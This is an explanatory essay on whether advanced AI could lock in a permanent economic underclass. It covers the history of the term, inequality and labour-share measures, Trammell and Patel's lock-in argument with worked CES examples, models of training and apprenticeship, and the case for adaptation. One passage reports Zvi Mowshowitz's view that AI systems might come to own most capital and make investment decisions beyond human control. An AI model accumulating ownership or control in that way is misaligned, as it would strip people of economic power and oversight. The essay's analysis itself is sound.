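# Would advanced AI create a permanent economic underclass?

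## What a permanent economic underclass would be

A permanent economic underclass is a large group of people whose low economic position lasts for life, passes to their children and has no ordinary way out. Since 2025 the phrase has mostly referred to the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over most paid work, that wage earners will lose their bargaining power, and that whoever owns companies, land or shares at that point will keep their economic advantage and pass it to their heirs. Some people who build AI hold a version of this fear, but most economists do not expect the extreme version.

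The extreme version assumes full automation, in which machines can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as people. No economy has reached that point, so the evidence comes from partial automation and from other shocks, such as factory closures and the decline of industrial towns. Much of the dispute is about how well that evidence applies to full automation.

### Where the phrase comes from

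The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal used the word "under-class" in *Challenge to Affluence* (1963, though some later scholars give 1962), in a chapter translated into Spanish as *Desempleo y pobreza en los Estados Unidos*. He meant "unemployed and, gradually, unemployable persons and families" whom American prosperity was leaving behind, and he remarked that English speakers did not seem to use the word. He argued that employers required more schooling as they automated. A labourer who lost his job could not get that schooling without help, however bright or willing he was, and poor districts did not provide it to his children either. Myrdal concluded that a class line was hardening into something close to a caste line, while opportunity widened for everybody above it.

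Myrdal knew of a counterexample. During the Great Depression, studies found that a large share of the jobless were becoming unemployable, yet nearly all of them went back to work once the war revived demand for labour. He doubted that this could happen again, because the next expansion would want educated workers and pass over many of the rest. But the economist Brad DeLong (2026) points out in *READING*, a newsletter post on the book, that the decade after Myrdal's forecast had some of the strongest growth in modern American history, and unemployment fell sharply. Both recoveries depended on employers needing more workers. Full automation would remove that need, so the failure of the forecast is less reassuring than it looks, and DeLong himself asks whether the long-run worry behind it was right.

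For about fifteen years, few writers used the word "underclass", and those who did mostly meant the long-term poor. Aponte, in *Definitions of the Underclass*, traces the change largely to August 1977, when *Time* magazine ran a cover story on the subject soon after looting during a blackout in New York. Its pictures showed Black and Hispanic residents of big-city ghettos, and its text focused on crime and welfare. The journalist Ken Auletta then concluded, in articles in 1981 and a book in 1982, that behaviour as well as poverty set the underclass apart. Aponte thinks this is a mistake because defining the underclass by behaviour assumes that many poor people caused their own poverty.

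*Defining and Measuring the Underclass* (Danziger, Ellwood and colleagues, 1989) reports that by the end of the 1980s researchers had better data but still no agreed definition. Even when they agreed on the facts, they disagreed about the causes. Lawrence Mead argued that jobless young Black men were turning down low-paid work that could have led to something better. The sociologist William Julius Wilson replied that economic change in the inner cities had cut them off from the networks through which people find jobs. Another sociologist, Loïc Wacquant, attended the planning meetings for a $6 million research programme on the underclass, and recalls in *The Invention of the "Underclass"* (2022) that its officers refused to give even a working definition. He regards the word as an expression of middle-class fear and notes that it dropped out of public debate after the welfare reform of 1996.

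The word "underclass" has returned in the phrase "permanent underclass". People were already using the phrase half-jokingly online when Kyle Chayka wrote about it in *The New Yorker* in October 2025. Jasmine Sun, who writes about the culture of Silicon Valley, published a New York Times essay, "Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass", on 30 April 2026. In her companion piece, *notes on AI, labor, and China*, Sun (2026) summarises the fear that many ordinary people will lose their economic leverage as machines take their jobs. She told the podcast 80,000 Hours that most people who use the phrase do not literally believe it, but some act on it anyway. A friend of hers, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, reported that about half her cohort had decided to finish early and join AI companies. Sun attributes part of that rush to the belief that anyone without a stake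 in AI will have no leverage later.

City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, from May 2026, uses the phrase in its 1980s sense, which was associated with crime, drug abuse and joblessness. Most people who use the phrase now mean something closer to what Myrdal meant, but he feared for people without schooling, while they also fear for graduates and programmers.

### Five claims in one phrase

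The idea of a permanent economic underclass combines five claims: the group is large, its economic position is low, its members stay there for life, their children inherit that position, and politics does not undo it. Evidence can support some of these claims and refute others.

The old and new debates differ most in how many people they concern. In 1987, 13.5 percent of Americans were poor by the official measure, and Danziger and colleagues put the persistently poor at only a third to a half of that group, or roughly 5 to 7 percent of the population. Researchers at the time considered the underclass smaller still, because they excluded people such as elderly widows who were poor for years but lived in ordinary neighbourhoods. People in the AI industry who tell Sun that the median person is in trouble are talking about half the population or more.

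A low economic position can be absolute or relative. Absolute poverty means having too little by a fixed standard, such as the $4,000 a year for a family that Myrdal used when he counted 38 million poor Americans in 1960. A low relative position means having little compared with other people. Suppose AI raises a worker's income from $20,000 to $40,000, adjusted for inflation, while the average income rises from $60,000 to $600,000. The worker's income has doubled, but it has fallen from a third of the average to a fifteenth. Cheap goods may make that worker's life comfortable, but the worker is less able to compete for things that go to the highest bidder, such as land in the best places and perhaps political influence. A forecast that AI will make everyone richer therefore doesn't rule out an underclass in the relative sense.

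To find out whether a position lasts through life, researchers have to follow the same people over many years, because a single year's poverty count mixes people who are poor briefly with those who stay poor. A loss can also last a lifetime without reaching the next generation. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, whom Sun quotes, says of technological change that "the short run can be a lifetime". A fifty-year-old who loses her trade may never recover, while her children train for something else. That would be a serious harm but not a permanent underclass.

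Myrdal was gloomy about the American politics of his time. The poor were unorganised and voted less than others, so both parties made them vague promises before elections and did little afterwards. He wanted retraining, public works and better benefits. In October 1963, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the programme sensible but complained that Myrdal never explained who would vote or fight for it. The same complaint applies to Sun, who calls the production of an underclass a policy choice, which assumes that voters and governments would still have the power to choose. It is also unclear what would count as undoing an underclass. A state could end absolute poverty by paying everybody a decent income and still leave most people in a low relative position with no way to rise.

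### The measures

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. If a country earns $100 and $60 of it is pay, the labour share is 60 percent. The other $40, the capital share, goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. A falling labour share is bad for people who own little, but it does not create an underclass by itself. If every citizen owned an equal part of the capital, the labour share could fall to zero and incomes would be equal.

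The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If the richest tenth split 70 percent of all income evenly, and everyone else split the remaining 30 percent evenly, the coefficient would be 0.6. South Africa is close to this, with a coefficient of about 0.63 and some 70 percent of pre-tax income going to the top tenth, according to DeLong. He adds that public spending and grants there lower the pre-tax figure by more than 0.2, but that an economy whose productive core employs few people keeps recreating the inequality. The coefficient also doesn't measure who moves up or down, so it doesn't show that a prosperous Black professional class has grown up since apartheid while the poorer half of the Black population has stayed more or less stuck.

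Relative mobility is how weakly a child's income rank depends on the parents' rank. Absolute mobility is the share of children who grow up to earn more than their parents did. If every child earned double what their parents had earned, absolute mobility would be 100 percent, but there would be no relative mobility because everyone would keep the same rank as their parents.

Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer closed, moved, cut work or abolished the position. It excludes quitting and dismissal for poor work. These exclusions make displacement useful as evidence of how job loss affects earnings, because displaced workers' later pay is less likely to reflect failings that would have kept it low anyway.

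The corresponding idea for countries is convergence, in which poorer countries grow faster than richer ones and the gap in average income narrows. Convergence tends to be slow. If a country has a tenth of the rich world's average income and grows at 5 percent a year per person while the rich world grows at 2 percent, it needs about 80 years to catch up. At 3 percent against 2, it needs well over two centuries. The gap here is a ratio, and the difference in dollars can keep widening for a long time while the ratio shrinks.

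### How quickly a bad start fades

People inherit economic position to varying degrees, and small changes in the odds add up over generations. If 40 percent of children born into the bottom group stay there as adults, and 15 percent of children born elsewhere fall into it, then being born into the group raises the chance of being in it as an adult by 25 percentage points.

Among the grandchildren of people who began at the bottom, 40 percent have parents at the bottom and 60 percent do not, so the share who end up there is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.15, or 25 percent. Among the grandchildren of people who began elsewhere, the share is 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.15, or 18.75 percent. The difference has shrunk to 6.25 percentage points. Each generation multiplies it by 0.25 (40 percent minus 15 percent), so after three generations less than 2 percent of the original difference is left.

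If the odds are 95 percent and 1 percent, the multiplier is 0.94. About 83 percent of the difference then remains after three generations, and it falls by half after about eleven generations, or roughly three centuries.

| Generation | Share at the bottom, 40%/15% odds: line began at the bottom | Same odds: line began elsewhere | Share at the bottom, 95%/1% odds: line began at the bottom | Same odds: line began elsewhere |
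|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 40.0% | 15.0% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| Grandchildren | 25.0% | 18.8% | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Great-grandchildren | 21.3% | 19.7% | 85.9% | 2.8% |

In the long run, 20 percent of people in the more mobile society are in the bottom group, compared with about 17 percent in the rigid one. A survey of incomes in a single year would show little difference between the two societies, and the rigid one would look slightly better because its bottom group is smaller.

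The arithmetic assumes that only the parents' position counts, but a grandparent's money or a bad neighbourhood can make the effect of birth fade more slowly. It also holds the odds constant, whereas the worry about AI is that they would change. The multiplier can mislead when the underclass is very large. If 99 percent of children born at the bottom stayed there and 90 percent of all others fell in, the multiplier would be only 0.09. Birth would hardly matter, because nearly everyone would end up at the bottom. The multiplier therefore has to be read alongside the share of people who get out.

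### Three views, and four kinds of evidence

Some people expect lock-in, meaning any process that makes today's economic position determine later positions more strongly. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have argued for this view on the ground that owners of capital would no longer need workers. Many economists instead expect adaptation, in which people, places or countries regain ground after a loss, as they often have after earlier technologies. A third view is that the same machines could lead to lock-in or adaptation, depending on policy: who owns the machines, whom the state taxes and how it spends the money.

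These views make predictions about individuals, places, families and countries, and research on one of the four does not settle the others. Studies of displaced workers follow individuals, while studies of industrial decline usually follow places, even as people move away. Mobility research compares parents with their children, and convergence research compares national averages. A poor country can catch up with rich ones while its poorest families stay where they were. A region can also regain jobs without the people who lost them recovering. Sun gives the example of Pennsylvania, where hospitals replaced steel as a source of jobs. Not every steelworker was willing to retrain, and the new care jobs were badly paid and as brutal as the old factory work.

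## The case that advanced AI would freeze economic positions

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless something interrupts the process, such as a war, a spendthrift heir or a heavy tax. Rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people and earn more on their savings. Trammell and Patel reply in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

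They use "full automation" to mean a world in which machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. They do not forecast when it will arrive. People in that world might still work, and might even earn very high wages, so the argument is about relative position.

### Why piling up capital has raised wages

A worker gets a lot of use out of the first hammer and very little out of the third. If the owners of hammers keep buying more, each hammer earns less, and wages rise because the owners have to compete for workers to use them. Trammell and Patel argue that this effect has usually been strong enough to stop the rich from widening income gaps by accumulating capital.

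They compare capital owners to a small group who own every oasis in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more and barely moves the price of water. If all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls by more than enough to offset the extra sales, so their combined income drops and everybody else gains.

This correction depends on owners needing workers. Trammell and Patel, like most economists, reject Piketty's view that capital had been replacing labour fairly easily for centuries, so that more capital meant a bigger share of income for its owners. Their evidence is good. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. And if machines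 could already replace people, economies could have kept accelerating just by building machines that build machines, but the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady pace.

Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was scarcer relative to output than before or since. Capital owners' share of income dipped, although the standard view implies that it should have risen. Trammell and Patel answer that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades, which could have held down its income.

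### What changes when machines can do the work

Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity function, in which output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a sets the weight of capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily production swaps labour for capital when their relative price changes. In a competitive market, firms pay for capital and labour what the last unit of each adds to output:

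return on capital = a(Y/K)^(1/σ)

wage = (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1/σ)

Total capital income is the return times K, and total labour income is the wage times L. Dividing one by the other removes Y:

capital income ÷ labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Extra capital per worker raises the owners' share if σ is above 1 and shrinks it if σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative.

Suppose the capital share starts at one third, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.6, the exponent is −2/3 and the ratio falls to 0.108, a capital share of about 10 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 1/2 and the ratio rises to 1.58, a capital share of about 61 percent. The table gives the other results, with each starting level set to 1.

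| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 1.58 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0.22 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 61% | 2.96 | 1.72 | 0.54 | 5.44 |
| Perfect substitutes | 83% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.6, a tenfold increase in capital cuts its owners' income by more than half. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, each new machine earns as much as the last one, and none of the gain reaches workers.

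Wages rise at elasticities of both 0.6 and 2. At an elasticity of 2, they would rise elevenfold if capital per worker grew a thousandfold, although capital owners would then take 94 percent of all income. A falling labour share means that people who live only on wages fall behind, though it does not by itself make them poor. When capital per worker grows tenfold at an elasticity of 2, the wage falls from 67 to 39 percent of output per worker.

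These figures reflect a change only in the amount of capital. AI also changes what machines can do, which can directly lower wages. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1. Wages still rise over a range of elasticities above 1, including the paper's baseline, but they fall if AI is a perfect substitute for workers.

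Recent American data are consistent with the milder outcome. The labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The paper estimates that more automation would lower the share again while raising average wages. It adds that pay could still fall in some sectors, and that inequality would grow because few people own much capital.

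Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share might rise if people stay essential for some important goods. They expect it to fall to zero only once labour is no longer a bottleneck. The economist Brian Albrecht discusses that prediction in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026).

### Who owns the capital now

If all income came from capital, income would be distributed the same way as ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They add that about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

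Official statistics differ from all three figures. The Census Bureau's Gini coefficient for household income before tax is about 0.49. The essay's 0.42 is close to the World Bank's number, which counts income after taxes and benefits. For wealth, the Federal Reserve's accounts give the richest 1 percent of households about 31 percent of the total, the next 9 percent about 36 percent, the next 40 percent about 30 percent and the poorer half about 2.5 percent. These shares would produce a coefficient of about 0.74 if wealth were equal within each group. Because it isn't, the true figure must be higher, and estimates from the Federal Reserve's household survey usually exceed 0.8. Trammell and Patel's original figure of 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, was probably more accurate than the one they replaced it with when the report went offline.

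The 25 percent looks too high. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the median family in the poorest quarter still had a net worth of a few thousand dollars, so fewer than one family in eight had nothing. But that wealth, often in a car, produces no income. For a world without wages, the more relevant number is the share of American households that get practically no income from financial and productive capital, which is almost 60 percent according to Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?*.

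Ownership of public shares is even more unequal. The wealthiest 1 percent of households hold 54 percent of them, the next 9 percent hold 39 percent, and the poorer half hold 1 percent. Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.9 from these groups and conclude that the real one is well above that. They are right that it is higher, because ignoring differences within the groups can only lower the result.

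The kind of wealth people own matters too. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A modest house near Kansas City plays no part in making robots, computers or energy, so its owner may gain little even if company owners gain a lot.

Small investors also have trouble buying into young AI companies, which often stay private for years. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, by Trammell and Patel's count. Public listings can reduce this obstacle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so anyone can now buy its shares. But much of the gain had already gone to insiders. Herbst (2026), in *Fourteen to One*, reports that about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion at the end of that day, slightly more than the combined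 wealth of the poorest third of American households. That averages roughly $82 million per person, compared with $9,600 per household. Still, many of those employees presumably grew rich by joining a young company rather than by inheriting, and Trammell and Patel expect that kind of mobility to disappear.

### How saving, returns and inheritance would fix the order

Trammell and Patel think income inequality would settle at a very high level after full automation, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95, if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an earlier version of the lock-in argument that goes no further than this case. In that version, everyone has equally good AI advisers,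 so every fortune grows at the same rate and nobody can overtake anyone else by working or founding a business.

In practice, some people would save more than others or earn higher returns, and nothing would correct the resulting gap. Fagereng, Guiso, Malacrino and Pistaferri, in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020), used Norwegian tax records to measure how much returns differed between 2004 and 2015. A dollar invested at the start of that period would have grown to about $1.50 by the end for somebody at the 75th percentile of wealth, and to about $2.40 for somebody in the top 0.1 percent. Rich people took more risk, but that explains only part of the gap, because they also earned higher returns within the same class of asset. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments also earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. He thought this was because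 they could afford better managers and had a wider choice of investments.

Such differences compound. If one family earns 10 percent a year on its wealth and another earns 7 percent, and neither spends any of it, the ratio between their fortunes grows by a factor of 2.3 in 30 years and about 16 in a century. If a family earns 10 percent but spends 3 percent of its wealth each year, its fortune also grows at only 7 percent.

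At present, people with no wealth can start to build it by investing part of their wages. Someone who invests $10,000 of pay every year at a 7 percent return has about $945,000 after 30 years. Without a wage, a person who starts with no wealth would have no money to invest.

Today, new companies also change people's economic positions by making some founders and early employees rich. If AI systems start and run the companies instead, those gains will go to the systems' owners.

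Parents now pass on knowledge, culture and genes, all of which affect what a child can earn from work. Trammell and Patel expect these to lose their economic importance. A child's economic position would then depend on how much wealth the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. If one heir spent the fortune, no later generation could earn it back. Rich families would therefore have a strong reason to use trusts, which give descendants an income but stop them from spending the capital.

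How people invest also matters over very long periods. The Kelly rule tells an investor how much risk to take to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which in effect means long-run growth. Taking less risk than this slows growth, while taking too much eventually leads to losses that undo the gains. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who roughly follow the rule end up owning almost everything. If the rich also have better opportunities, the winners come from among those who were richest at the start. The essay advises everyone else to take unusual risks, but warns that they will probably go bust.

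Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to poor countries, which would lose the advantage of cheap labour. They think only a steep worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

The conclusion follows fairly directly from the premises, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *Dos Capital*. He objects to the essay's unstated premises that humans will remain the main owners of capital, that they will keep control of their investment decisions although AI outthinks them, and that legal systems will respect property claims of any size indefinitely. He thinks these conditions would be unlikely to hold in a world with such capable AI, and that AI systems could end up owning most of the capital. That would not help people without property, but today's rich might lose their positions too, so the forecast of a permanent hierarchy among humans is less secure than the forecast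 that labour loses its value.

### Models of automation and wealth

Automation can widen wealth gaps even if everyone earns the same return and nobody inherits any wealth. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2019) presents a model in which people start life with no assets and build up savings over time. Automation raises the demand for capital, but people supply more of it only if they earn a higher return, so the return on wealth rises and stays higher. Those who have been saving for a long time then pull further ahead of those who have just begun.

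In the model, if a fraction p of people die each year and a survivor's income grows at rate g, the share of people whose income has reached x times their starting wage is x^(−p/g). This is a Pareto distribution, which economists commonly use to describe top incomes. Because g equals p times the net capital share (capital's share of income after depreciation), the exponent depends only on that share. Among people with the same wage, the top 1 percent would receive about 4.6 percent of income if the net capital share were one third, and 10 percent if it were one half.

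Moll and colleagues also find that wages can stagnate or fall in the long run, because part of the productivity gain goes to owners of capital as a higher return. The result depends on how willingly people supply capital. In models where savers provide any amount at an unchanged return, automation greatly increases investment and raises average wages. In Moll and colleagues' own model, the automation of routine American jobs since 1980 accounts for about 60 percent of the change in relative wages. It also lowers real wages at the bottom and middle and concentrates capital income at the top.

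Interest rates on safe assets have been falling for decades, which is hard to reconcile with rising returns to wealth. The published version, *Uneven growth*, adds several types of asset because their returns have moved differently. The model also leaves out inherited fortunes, because every newborn starts without assets. But children in the model have the same skills as the parents they replace, so if automation holds down the pay of low-skilled workers, their descendants stay badly paid too. On wealth, the model supports an earlier step in Trammell and Patel's argument, that automation helps people who already have savings more than people who don't.

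*Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) studies an economy in which the share of tasks done by machines approaches 100 percent. Workers can still matter in this economy, because the few tasks left to them may become more valuable. The paper derives a condition for "capital dominance", in which all national income goes to the owners of capital.

Some recent models, compared in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), also include financial markets that serve some households worse than others. A family that pays high fees or cannot reach the best investments loses little while it lives mainly on pay, but far more once savings are its only source of income. The paper itself examines when the income from machines could generate enough saving to pay for their further expansion. Beyond that point, automation would no longer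 need even workers' savings.

### How the wage ladder could break first

Trammell and Patel's argument depends on machines being able to do nearly everything. But people without rich parents could lose the chance to rise long before then, because they mostly get ahead through well-paid jobs.

*The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) focuses on "homoploutic" people, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth", who are in the top tenth for labour income, capital income and total income. About 30 percent of the top tenth of Americans are homoploutic, or 3 percent of the population. In Mexico less than 1 percent of the population is, because the rich there do not live on wages, and doctors and lawyers rarely own enough property to rank among the top capitalists. Only about a fifth of the top tenth of Americans were homoploutic in the 1980s, according to Milanović (2025), who estimates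 with Yonatan Berman that the increase explains about 20 percent of the rise in US income inequality since 1980.

Milanović and Gilman report that homoploutic Americans receive an average of about $20,500 per person from capital each year, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. They still have a salary when the stock market has a bad year, and they still have a portfolio if they lose their jobs. A family that lives on pay alone has no such protection.

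If AI devalued well-paid work, a senior programmer who had already bought shares with years of salary would still have an income, but a junior one would lose the salary needed to buy them. It is unclear how many people would lose a real opportunity. Milanović points out that homoploutic people, who have high incomes from both work and capital, may have inherited their capital or saved it from high pay, and that nobody has yet followed them over time to find out which is more common. If most of them saved it, AI would end a way of building wealth that many people now use, but if most inherited it, few people build wealth that way even now.

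In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović imagines where this could lead in a rich country. The bottom class has no work and lives on state payments. Service workers on low or moderate pay are above it, and could lose their jobs to AI at any time. The homoploutic class comes next and might grow, because its members can afford shares in the most profitable companies. The top class consists of perhaps thousands of people with extraordinary fortunes. Milanović calls this a sketch because he thinks nobody can yet calculate the effects of such a general technology. He also expects AI to wipe out the value of much existing capital, which would impoverish some of today's capitalists.

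A career can also become harder to enter while its senior jobs still pay well. As the economist Gary Becker noted, firms hesitate to pay for general training because a competitor can hire the worker afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers recover the cost of training through juniors' routine work. A law firm, for example, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by a first-year associate. AI can now do a growing part of this routine work.

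Garicano and Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI reduces what a beginner can offer, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive, which makes training more worthwhile. The outcome depends on the ratio between what a fully trained person produces and what a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI produces. If this ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.718, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end the career path. If a trained lawyer's work is worth $600 an hour and the novice's is worth $150, the ratio is 4, which is above the threshold. If AI improves until the novice has to produce $300 an hour to beat it, while the trained lawyer reaches $700, the ratio falls to 2.3 and training gets shorter.

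A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces Z a year, and a trainee works unpaid for T years but can leave at any time with whatever he has learned. He stays only if finishing is worth at least as much as leaving, so with a yearly discount rate r, his output at time t can be no more than Z × e^(−r(T − t)). The senior collects that output, and its discounted total is T × Z × e^(−rT), which is largest when T = 1/r. At a discount rate of 10 percent, training lasts ten years, and the trainee starts at Z/e, or about 37 percent of full productivity. If AI can already do more than that, the senior has to start the trainee at a higher level and has less knowledge left to sell.

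In this simplified version, training and profit decline gradually as the ratio falls below e. At a ratio of 2, training takes about seven years instead of ten, and the senior's profit is only 6 percent lower than it would be without the AI floor. At a ratio of 1.2, training takes less than two years and the profit is almost 60 percent lower. The arrangement collapses when AI nearly matches the expert, or sooner if hiring and supervision cost enough to end it.

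Apprenticeships can also get worse without any fall in junior employment. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each novice works for one expert and later becomes as skilled as that expert. Suppose there are as many experts as novices and each working expert needs five novices. The best fifth of experts then train the whole next generation. If machines take over enough junior tasks that each expert needs only four novices, the best quarter do the training. Output rises immediately, because machines do the routine work better and more experts can produce. But some novices now learn from weaker mentors and become weaker mentors themselves, so later growth can slow.

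AI can instead increase the number of places for novices if it saves experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects. Ide thinks the early evidence on junior hiring fits a loss of places better, perhaps because the time savings are still small.

In Ide's model, as in Garicano and Rayo's, beginners have no money and cannot borrow against their future skill, so they can get training only in exchange for their labour. In reality, some beginners have parents who could pay a firm to train them or support them through years of unpaid work. If AI makes junior labour nearly worthless, these parents could still buy their children a place with the best mentors that equally able children from poorer families could not afford.

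## The case that workers and economies would adapt

People who expect adaptation usually start with earlier fears about automation. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the mass job losses it expected. Deming, Ong and Summers note in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025) that those losses never came and that a larger share of Americans have jobs now than in 1964. Much of the increase came from women entering paid work.

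City Journal makes the usual argument that people's wants are unlimited, so when a machine takes over one kind of work, employers can use the freed labour for something else. Nobody can name the new jobs in advance, just as nobody could have listed the jobs that the printing press or the airplane would create. The magazine adds that the people most exposed to AI are skilled office workers, who can change jobs more easily than most.

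But unlimited wants only guarantee demand for goods and services. They create jobs if people remain the cheapest way to produce some of those things, as they have after every new technology so far.

### How automation removes and creates work

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a collection of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). It also makes output cheaper, which leaves customers with more to spend and raises demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have the advantage also appear, bringing labour back into production (the reinstatement effect).

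The effect on pay follows from a simple identity:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose the economy spends equal amounts on 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so the labour share is 60 percent. If machines take over six of those tasks, the labour share falls to 54 percent, and wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 11 percent. A machine that is far cheaper than the worker it replaces might raise output that much, but one that is barely cheaper will not. Acemoglu and Restrepo call barely cheaper machines, such as self-service checkouts, "so-so" technologies. To bring the labour share back to 60 percent, the economy would need 15 new tasks for people, who would then do 69 out of 115.

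New tasks have often arrived on that scale. Electricity created work for electrical engineers, and computers created work for software developers. But nothing guarantees that reinstatement will offset displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that employment in the United States grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. Under full automation, machines could do each new task as well and as cheaply as people from the day it appeared, so new tasks would no longer restore labour's share.

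Automation can also increase employment in the job it affects. Suppose a manual takes a translator ten hours at $50 an hour, so each manual costs $500, and customers order 1,000 a year. AI then takes over some of the hours at $5 each. If it takes over four, the price falls to $320. Whether translators get more work depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly orders respond to a lower price. The table assumes that this elasticity is constant.

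| Hours per manual done by AI | Price | Total human hours, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | $320 | 7,500 | 9,375 | 14,648 |
| 9 | $95 | 2,294 | 5,263 | 27,701 |
| 9.9 | $54.50 | 303 | 917 | 8,417 |
| 10 | $50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When AI does four hours of the work, employment rises if the elasticity is above about 1.14. At an elasticity of 2, translators' total hours nearly triple by the time AI does 90 percent of the job, then fall to zero as AI takes over the rest. Translators who had seen demand grow through years of automation would have no warning of this fall, which is one reason to be careful about applying evidence from partial automation to full automation.

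Demand also depends on what people buy as they get richer. Farm employment collapsed because farmers became more productive and people only need so much food. Deming and colleagues think education and health care are different, because richer people want to learn more and live longer, so they doubt that higher productivity would greatly reduce employment in those sectors.

### Why people might still work alongside better machines

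People could have useful work even if machines outperformed them at everything. In 1817, the economist David Ricardo made the underlying argument, known as comparative advantage, about trade between countries.

Suppose a machine can produce either 20 designs or 4 lessons in an hour, while a person can produce either 1 design or 1 lesson. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to teach a lesson it could make five designs, while a person could make only one. With 100 machine hours, 100 human hours and 100 lessons to teach, the machines could do all the teaching in 25 hours and make 1,500 designs in the other 75, while people made 100 more. If people did the teaching instead, the machines could make 2,000 designs, which is 400 more than the combined 1,600.

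This works only if the machines, or the computing power that runs them, are scarce. If there were enough machines to produce every design and lesson that anyone would pay for, nobody would gain by hiring a teacher to free up machine time. Chips, energy and land are limited, so some scarcity seems likely. But hiring and supervising people also costs money, which could cancel out a small gain.

Comparative advantage guarantees some work under these conditions, but not a decent wage. A person who teaches for an hour saves a quarter of an hour of machine time. If a machine rents for $40 an hour, an employer will pay the teacher at most $10. If the rent falls to 40 cents because companies build many more machines, the teacher can earn at most 10 cents. Designs would also be cheaper, so the wage would still buy five of them. But housing, food and energy might not get cheaper, because they depend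 on resources that machines also use and their owners also want. If the law set a minimum wage above 10 cents, the teacher would have no job.

### A century of changing occupations

Deming and colleagues measured how quickly Americans' occupations have changed since 1880, mainly from census data. They sorted jobs into 20 groups, calculated how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, and added up the changes, ignoring whether they were gains or losses. They call this total "churn". Sales jobs, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn for that decade.

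The mix of occupations changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period studied. It changed most from 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's share fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railways. Professional jobs, which include managers, teachers and doctors, grew from less than 10 percent of employment in 1880 to about 45 percent in 2024. This is good evidence that an economy can replace most of its occupations without running out of work.

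The changes were slow, however. More than 40 percent of workers were in farming in 1880 and about 3 percent in 1970, a fall of roughly 4 percentage points per decade. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting twenty years later, and half of factory capacity still ran without electricity in the early 1920s. At that pace, much of the adjustment can happen between generations, as farmers' children take other jobs. Deming and colleagues expect AI's effects to unfold over decades as well. If AI spreads much faster, more people will have to change occupations mid-career.

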